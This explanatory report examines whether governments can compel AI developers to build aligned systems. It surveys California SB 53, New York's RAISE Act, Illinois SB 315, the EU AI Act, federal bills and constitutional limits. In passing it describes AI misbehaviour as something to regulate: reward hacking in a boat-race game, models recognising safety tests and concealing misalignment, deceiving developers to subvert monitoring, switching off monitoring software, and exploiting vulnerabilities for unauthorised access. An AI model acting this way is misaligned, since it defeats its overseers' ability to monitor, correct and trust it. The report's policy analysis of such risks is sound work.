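# Can governments compel AI developers to build aligned systems, and would such mandates survive their exceptions?

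## What would a law requiring aligned AI have to say?

An alignment mandate is a law that requires the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make it aligned, or to take specified steps towards that, and penalizes developers that fail to comply. A system is aligned if it pursues the aims that people mean it to pursue, including when nobody is watching. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the American states introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. An alignment mandate would have to specify which companies it binds, what they must do, how their compliance is checked, and whom it exempts.

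The sanctions matter to the definition. Governments also publish strategies and voluntary guidance on AI, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) warns against treating these as interchangeable with legislation. Guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute yet carry no penalty for companies that ignore it. Even a statutory duty may have little effect until an agency writes the rules that supply its working details.

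### Aligned with what?

The legal scholar Jack Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, defines alignment as getting a system to identify human objectives and carry them out consistently with human values. In his example, a user asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a night when the town is hosting the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best room left costs $1,000, but an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis costs much less. The right booking depends on whether the user is coming for the race and how much they mind the crowds, which the user hasn't specified.

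If a system tries to design a cure for cancer and fails, Boeglin treats that as a lack of capability, not misalignment. Alignment also differs from safety. Driverless taxis in San Francisco have stopped in the middle of the road when they encountered dense fog or downed wires, which may be the most cautious response but is not what a passenger in a hurry wants. A law requiring safe AI would therefore cover different failures from a law requiring aligned AI.

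Misalignment can begin in training, when developers reward a system for something they can measure instead of what they want. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a well-known case from 2016. Researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would require finishing the race quickly. The agent scored more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, while it hit other boats and occasionally caught fire. Researchers call this reward hacking. Ensuring that a system is aligned "including when nobody is watching" is a harder problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems recognised safety tests and at times concealed their misalignment.

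Kolt and colleagues divide alignment into a normative problem, specifying how a system should act, and a technical problem, getting it to act that way. A legislature can order developers to work on the technical problem only after someone has settled the normative one.

A law could define alignment as following the intent of the user or the developer. According to Kolt and colleagues, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have mainly steered them to follow users' instructions, advance the developer's interests and avoid certain kinds of harm, under specifications that the companies typically write themselves. But the user and developer can want different things. In the hotel example, the developer might earn a higher commission on a room that suits the user worse.

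A law could also require AI systems to follow certain values, such as honesty or avoiding harm, whatever the user wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) raises the difficulty of choosing those values. People disagree about them, and AI developers are not a representative sample of society. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who also object that developers are unrepresentative, favour aligning AI with the law itself, because it is more objective than "human values" and has a democratic origin. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of their proposal, replies that a capable agent could obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. To distinguish the letter of the law from its spirit, an agent would already need the moral and social judgment that the proposal's supporters hoped to do without. Kolt and colleagues propose law more modestly, as a minimum standard of behaviour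 that other alignment methods can build on.

The same act can fit a user's intent but conflict with the law or with a given set of values. Suppose a head teacher tells an AI agent to raise the school's average score in a state mathematics test. The agent could move the weakest pupils into a course that is exempt from the test. If the head only wants a higher score and the rules allow the transfers, the agent has followed her intent and broken no law, but it has failed on any set of values that gives weight to the pupils' education. It could instead read the pupils' confidential medical records without permission, find that a dozen of them cannot see the board, and arrange glasses for them. That would satisfy the head and help the pupils, but it would break the law. Or the agent could refuse to cancel music lessons to make room for mathematics. That would be lawful, and many parents would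 approve, but it is not what the head asked for. *AI Agents and the Law* holds that a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, never has authority that overrides the law. That principle rules out reading the medical records but does not settle the other two cases. A statute that required "aligned" systems without defining the term would let each developer choose which standard to meet.

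### The forms a mandate can take

A legislature that has chosen a target still has to choose what to demand.

| Form | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Outcome duty | Achieve a stated result, such as a failure rate below a set limit |
| Process duty | Follow a set procedure, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and acting on the findings |
| Disclosure duty | Publish or report information, such as test results and safety incidents |
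| Licensing before release | Obtain approval before putting the system into use |
| Prohibition | Refrain from building a kind of system, or from offering it for a named purpose |
| Liability after harm | Compensate the people whom the system injures |
| Purchase condition | Meet set terms in order to sell to the government |

Regulatory scholars call the outcome duty a performance standard. *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that such a standard sets a result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. This works well for a tool with one job. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) note that an AI braking system in a car can be given the same performance test as any other brake. They favour process duties for general-purpose models, which have too many uses for a uniform test to fit. They compare these duties to a leash, because the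 firm has room to explore but its managers and engineers must keep control of the system throughout. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find the same four stages of risk management in the British and European regimes they examined. Firms identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then correct what went wrong and improve the safeguards. They also find that this method has a weakness, because it relies on people foreseeing how a system may fail, and an agent that chooses its own means to a goal can act in ways that nobody foresaw.

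Curl and Rozenshtein report that disclosure duties are the most common way American states intervene with model developers, and among the least controversial. Disclosure alone does not stop a developer from releasing a system whose published test results are bad. Under a licensing scheme, the developer must win approval before release. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, would require developers to submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that they have managed a system's risks, and would delay release while the case was weak. A prohibition requires no such judgment about individual systems, which makes it simple to apply but blunt. Italy's data protection regulators at first barred ChatGPT from the country, whereas Illinois has banned only AI therapy chatbots.

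Liability applies after harm occurs, though the prospect of paying damages can also make a developer careful beforehand. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for relying on it. The paper holds that the general tools of the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, are already the most powerful means of governing new technology, and that special statutes for each invention entrench established firms, suppress experiment and prove brittle. Curl and Rozenshtein give the main reasons for doubt. Prevention is worth more when harm is irreversible, and the threat of damages deters less when the harm would exceed what the developer can pay. A misaligned system could cause both kinds of harm.

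A government can attach conditions to what it buys from AI developers instead of threatening to punish them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that customers, investors, insurers and cloud providers do business with an AI laboratory only if it accepts outside supervision, and a government can be a large customer. But a contract binds only those who sign it, as the paper concedes, and a developer can always give up the sale. The paper concludes that durable oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

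### Precise rules and open standards

Lawmakers can word any of these duties as a precise rule or as an open standard. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in which "Speed Limit 55" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. Some driving below 55 miles an hour is dangerous and some driving above it is safe, but drivers can follow the number and police can enforce it, and those benefits often outweigh the errors. For AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a requirement that systems be "safe and secure" with a requirement to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. The rule gives developers certainty and is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. The standard adapts to new circumstances, but it leaves developers uncertain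 and gives the regulator more work.

Another drawback of a precise rule is that it is a measurable stand-in for a purpose, like the points in the boat race. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, describe development pipelines that companies have organised around standard tests and safety audits, and argue that such measures degrade as developers optimise for them. They see benefits in replacing each degraded test with a better one, but argue that this treats a general problem as a series of local ones. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a rule that forbids developers to use race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes that correlate with race.

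An open standard such as "reasonable care" leaves whoever applies it to work out what it requires. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Courts have long experience of deciding what reasonable care means for a driver or a doctor, but Curl and Rozenshtein list its meaning for AI, along with the meaning of "safe enough", among the hard questions still open. Schuett and colleagues would still begin mostly with principles, under close oversight, and move towards rules over time. They state the assumptions behind this advice, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and accept that anyone who disputes them may prefer more rules from the start.

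### How systems escape a duty

An exception is any provision or practice that lets a system that could cause the harm escape the duty. Every law is limited in what it governs, whom, where and when. With AI, it is difficult to decide whom to regulate. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, a deployer adapts it and a user puts it to work. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how others will use them, and users may not know about those failures. A duty on developers alone can therefore miss risks that arise when others adapt or use the model. Timing also leaves gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that duties that begin when a company deploys a system or places it on the market may not reach a system that the company uses only internally.

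Numerical thresholds help determine what a law covers. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. US laws and bills mostly set the threshold at 10^26 and call models above it frontier models. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk, so Schuett and colleagues regard the threshold as a first filter. A developer could stay below it and still build a dangerous system. The LessWrong proposal bases its threshold on money spent and tries to address this problem with triggers that widen the law's coverage, for instance when a mid-sized developer demonstrates a worrying capability or when someone documents misuse.

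A carve-out removes a named category that the law would otherwise cover. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress put a royalty on equipment for making digital copies of music, but defined "digital musical recording" to exclude anything stored on a computer hard drive. The recording industry later sued the maker of an early MP3 player, which copied its files from hard drives. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply, while acknowledging that its decision would gut the statute, since any manufacturer could avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer. The Act was obsolete less than six years after its passage. The carve-out was a defeating exception, meaning that it exempted so much of what the law was meant to cover that the law no longer served its purpose.

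Other exceptions arise after a law takes effect. An official may have the power to grant a waiver, which excuses a particular developer or system from a duty that still applies to others. Developers may also be able to change the duty themselves. Some laws require a developer to follow its own safety framework, the document in which it publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state's Attorney General sue a developer that violates its own framework. A company with the power to amend its framework could therefore weaken the requirements it has to meet.

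A law can go unenforced against everyone, if the agency in charge lacks the mandate or budget to act, or it can be enforced selectively. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime for employees to look at social media on a work computer against company policy. A federal appeals court warned that prosecutors who seldom enforce such a broad crime are likely to enforce it arbitrarily.

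In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask whether companies can comply with a proposed AI regulation, and whether their compliance would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost. For an alignment mandate with exceptions, the questions become whether a government can impose the duty and check that developers meet it, and whether the duty covers enough of the risk. A law could pass one test and fail the other. For example, a duty to publish a safety report before each public release would be fairly easy to impose and check, but it would not cover any system that a company keeps for its own use.

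## What do current laws and bills require of developers?

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later. The European Union's AI Act has bound the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025. Members of the US Congress have introduced bills that would impose similar duties.

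The state laws share most of their wording, including their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million.

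### Duties to publish and report

The lightest duties are to disclose information. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller company's report can be a short notice giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets, or details whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it explains the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

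Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if the state agency agrees. All three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests, so the public learns less about internal models than about released ones.

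Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in the other two states. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as an incident. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. A model that escaped its developer's control but hurt nobody would therefore not meet that part of the definition.

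One kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Requiring developers to report such incidents comes close to a duty to report misalignment. However, the definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. One argument for this exclusion is that developers might run easier tests if they had to report every deception those tests provoked. But the exclusion also means that the state may receive no incident report until a model deceives its developer outside such a test.

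The laws also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large frontier developers may not misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks either. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

### Duties to follow a framework

SB 53 requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which turns promises that companies once made voluntarily into legal obligations. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risk that a model in internal use will circumvent oversight.

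This duty is procedural, and developers write the procedure themselves. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could set its threshold for dangerous capability very high and still meet this requirement. It can also revise the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The legislature declares in the bill's opening findings that safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care", but the sections that bind developers contain no general duty to take it.

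Supporters of this arrangement call it "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) set out the case for it in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed to serious harm. Frontier companies also hold much of the technical expertise. California therefore trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write later rules.

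Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They report that in the year after it passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since working on the guide, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

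SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. A developer's framework must describe ten subjects, including its use of third parties to assess risks, but the act does not require the developer to hire any. Developers send summaries of their internal assessments to the state, so officials can question the summaries but do not receive the underlying tests.

New York's version follows the same plan, with some additions. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so disclosure could expand without a new statute. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Illinois imposes the same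 condition from January 2027. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The duty to file it resembles a licence requirement, but does not require an official to judge whether the model is safe.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. It lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

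### Outside audits

Illinois was the first state to require AI developers to undergo an outside audit, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. Campaigners had sought the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

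The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to write, publish and follow a framework and to hire an auditor each year begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply with the audit requirement.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

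An audit of this kind makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but it does not test whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework allowed a developer to release a model that deceived its monitors in up to one test out of a hundred. The auditor could check whether the developer had measured the rate as promised and stayed within the limit, but the developer would still decide what rate was acceptable. The auditor can recommend changes only to improve compliance, and the audit provisions do not require a developer to get a good report before releasing a model.

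### Europe's duty to mitigate risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate" that risk, including its sources. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The three state laws require a developer to describe how it mitigates risk and then follow that description. The EU Act imposes the duty to mitigate directly, so a provider could breach it even while following its own framework.

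The European law also covers more kinds of harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Article 55 requires real mitigation of these risks but does not specify how far a provider must reduce them, so it is best understood as imposing a process duty rather than an outcome duty, which would set a measurable target.

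The act mentions alignment in its introductory recitals, which explain the law and help courts interpret it but impose no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists risks that international approaches have identified as needing attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital supports reading Article 55 to cover risks from misalignment, but it does not require providers to eliminate misalignment.

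The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the practical detail. Its chairs and vice-chairs describe the Code, in a statement on the chapter, as a voluntary tool that specifies one way to comply with the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a provider using the chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in real conditions.

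This assessment covers misalignment as a possible cause of harm. The chapter requires providers to consider a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that an appendix lists "misalignment with human intent" and "lawlessness" among the propensities, and the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities. A *Safety Security Framework* (2025) in the collection of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and gives misalignment as one possible cause.

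Signatories to the Code also commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they define in advance. Among current rules, this commitment comes closest to an alignment duty, because a signatory must look for misalignment, consider how it could lead to loss of control, and hold back if the resulting risk is too high. The provider makes that judgment first, but the regulator can disagree.

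That regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained enforcement powers, including the power to demand information and order further mitigation. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address. The change may be more gradual than the date suggests, because the Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient. The Commission adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

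In 2026 the EU delayed the act's rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover sensitive uses such as recruitment. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, with rules for certain regulated products following in 2028, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the change was still under negotiation. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, expanded the office's role by making it solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

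### Bans on unsafe deployment

American legislators have twice passed stronger requirements that never took effect. In 2024 the California legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened the working group whose report led to SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch".

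New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of RAISE, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The act also required the developer to implement appropriate safeguards against that risk. The ban was an outcome duty expressed as an open standard, so a company that had fully followed its written protocol could still have broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

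The first version was demanding in other ways too. It defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would have reached much internal use. Developers had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They also had to report when a model autonomously did something a user had not requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Unlike the present definition of loss of control, that clause did not require an injury.

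Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original article before it took effect and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The new article dropped the ban on deployment, the duty to implement safeguards and the requirement to keep repeatable test records. It also reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

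Although the amendments weakened some provisions, they also widened the range of risks that a developer must discuss in its framework, without restoring any limit on the risk it may take. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 and made evading human control a catastrophic risk in its own right.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme, which would study loss of control among other dangers, and to hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Developers could not deploy a system unless they complied, but the bill sets no result that a system must achieve in the tests.

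The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create three tiers of duties, each adding to the one below. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Any loss of control would count as an incident, even if it hurt no one. Large developers, which this bill defines mainly as those that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would also have to register, follow a published framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A Department of Commerce official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas the state laws largely let companies decide what to include.

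The top tier covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development and earned more than $5 billion over three years. They would have to hire a licensed independent verifier to assess whether the safeguards for both their internal and released models are adequate. The benchmark, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office, is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether this was enough.

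This would go further than the Illinois audit, because the verifier could find a framework inadequate even if the company had followed it. But the bill does not directly require the developer to meet the benchmark. Its penalties for the top tier cover failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or not submitting a response, but not inadequate mitigation or failure to make a recommended correction. Later regulations could require some corrections, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In ordinary cases, much of the pressure would fall on the verifier, which could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected.

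The FRONTIER Act would also override the main duties in the three state laws. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Risk management or alignment?

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Most demanding duty | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Follow a safety framework that the developer writes | Process |
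| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from January 2027 | Follow a safety framework that the developer writes | Process |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Follow a framework and hire an outside auditor each year | Process |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Process |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Submit to a verifier's assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | Process |
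| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Bill | Take part in federal testing before deployment | Process |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Repealed before taking effect | Do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Outcome |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Outcome |

None of these measures orders a developer to build an aligned system. Even the two outcome duties concerned the risk of disaster, not alignment. A ban on unreasonable risk could allow a misaligned model if its developer confined it so tightly that it posed little risk. The same ban could prohibit a model that faithfully carried out its user's wishes, because it could help a user make a biological weapon.

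Most everyday misalignment also falls outside the American measures. For example, they would not cover a booking assistant that favoured hotels paying its developer a higher commission, because the harm would not be catastrophic. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider, but it still requires a significant effect on the European market.

The measures differ in what they would require of a developer whose model is dangerously misaligned. Suppose a company finds, shortly before release, that its new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Under SB 53, the company would have to follow its own framework and summarise the relevant assessment in its transparency report. If the framework allowed release with a second layer of monitoring, the company could proceed. An Illinois auditor could later check that it had installed the second layer. In Europe, the company would have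 to mitigate any systemic risk regardless of what its framework allowed, and the AI Office could demand more. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether the extra monitoring was adequate. The first version of RAISE would have forbidden deployment if the remaining risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

A company might respond to any of these duties by retraining the model until it stopped interfering with the monitoring software, and a regulator or verifier might press it to do so. But none of the measures makes retraining a general requirement. If better monitoring or tighter restrictions reduced the risk enough, the developer could leave the model's tendency to interfere unchanged.

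## Do governments have the legal power to compel developers?

In the United States, Congress could probably impose most of the duties described so far, but it has not done so. Several states have imposed some of them over the White House's objections. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export control law to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. Whether government has the authority to compel developers is therefore a separate question from which level of government holds that authority and whether it uses it.

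### Constitutional limits

Congress may regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which includes the sale of access to AI models. State legislatures have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety. A challenger would therefore usually argue that a mandate violates a right, or that an agency has exceeded its powers. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, considers such objections to two proposals, one to license models and one to classify AI research. Mark concludes that the First Amendment's protection of speech may cover a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree but does not rule out regulation.

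A developer could argue that the First Amendment protects its model's code. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that computer code is speech, but it upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. By that reasoning, a legislature could require developers to stop their models from switching off monitoring software.

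A model's outputs look more like speech. In April 2026 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which required reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" to fit the state's views on fairness. Developers could make the same argument against an alignment mandate, since retraining is one of the main ways to align a model. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on the claim.

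The argument depends partly on whether a model's output counts as its developer's speech. A developer that writes a description of its model's character and trains the model to match makes choices rather like an editor's, but it does not choose or foresee each answer. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's claim that a chatbot had contributed to her son's death, declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The argument also depends on what "aligned" means. Courts are especially hostile to laws that prescribe opinions, as a law requiring "fair" or "patriotic" answers would, whereas a law requiring models to obey a shutdown command would regulate conduct.

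Disclosure duties can be challenged as compelled speech. The Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, finding that it probably forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. Publishing safety test results is closer to stating facts. SB 53's requirement to explain how a company approaches catastrophic risk involves more judgment, so it is somewhat easier to challenge.

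Unlike legislatures, agencies have only the powers that a legislature has given them. The Supreme Court decided in 2022 that a federal agency needs clear authorization from Congress to settle questions of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. An agency that relied on an old statute for a general power to order alignment would probably lose in court. It would be much safer if Congress passed a new statute directing it to set safety requirements for AI developers.

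Due process requires fair notice of what the law demands and, usually, a hearing before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark argues that the government must clearly define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. For instance, a company whose approved model already has millions of users has more to lose than one still waiting for approval.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would create licensed verifiers, includes a procedure designed with such objections in mind. Under the House text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The developer could then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would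 lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. However, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose several weeks of business before a judge considered whether the evidence was sound.

These objections affect some forms of mandate more than others. The table gives a rough assessment of how exposed each form would be.

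| Form | Free speech | Agency power, without a new statute | Due process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome duty | High if it prescribes opinions; low if it concerns human control | High | Medium, if the standard is vague |
| Process duty | Low | High | Low |
| Disclosure duty | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Licensing before release | High | High | High |
| Prohibition | Medium | High | Medium |
| Liability after harm | Medium, if the harm came from a model's words | Low, because courts apply it | Low |
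| Purchase condition | Low, unless it governs speech outside the contract | Low | Low |

Licensing is the most exposed to legal challenge. Courts presume that a requirement to obtain official approval before publishing is unconstitutional, so a developer would have a strong argument if it could persuade them that releasing a model is a form of publication. Licensing also lets an agency decide whether a company may sell its main product, so the agency's authority and procedures matter too. Outcome duties that prescribe the content of answers are also vulnerable. Duties to test models and secure their weights resemble the precautions that legislatures demand of other hazardous industries, and a developer would struggle to show that these duties suppress an opinion.

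The Justice Department joined xAI's suit with a different claim. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, it argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity. A law about catastrophic risk would probably not raise that problem, and Mark considers equal protection a minor obstacle to licensing.

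European regulators have more explicit powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a provider to mitigate a serious systemic risk from its model, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU bases the Act mainly on its authority to harmonize rules across the single market. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but allows proportionate limits on both. A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

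China's government faces fewer legal obstacles, because Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation as unconstitutional. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers that discover illegal output must correct it through measures such as training the model further. These rules come closer than the American and European laws to ordering alignment with a set of values. An American court would probably reject a similar duty because it prescribes political opinions.

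### Federal and state authority

In the United States, a developer can also argue that a duty came from the wrong level of government. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, as it did when it barred states from regulating airline prices and routes, and courts can infer preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal scheme. An executive order, by contrast, instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute.

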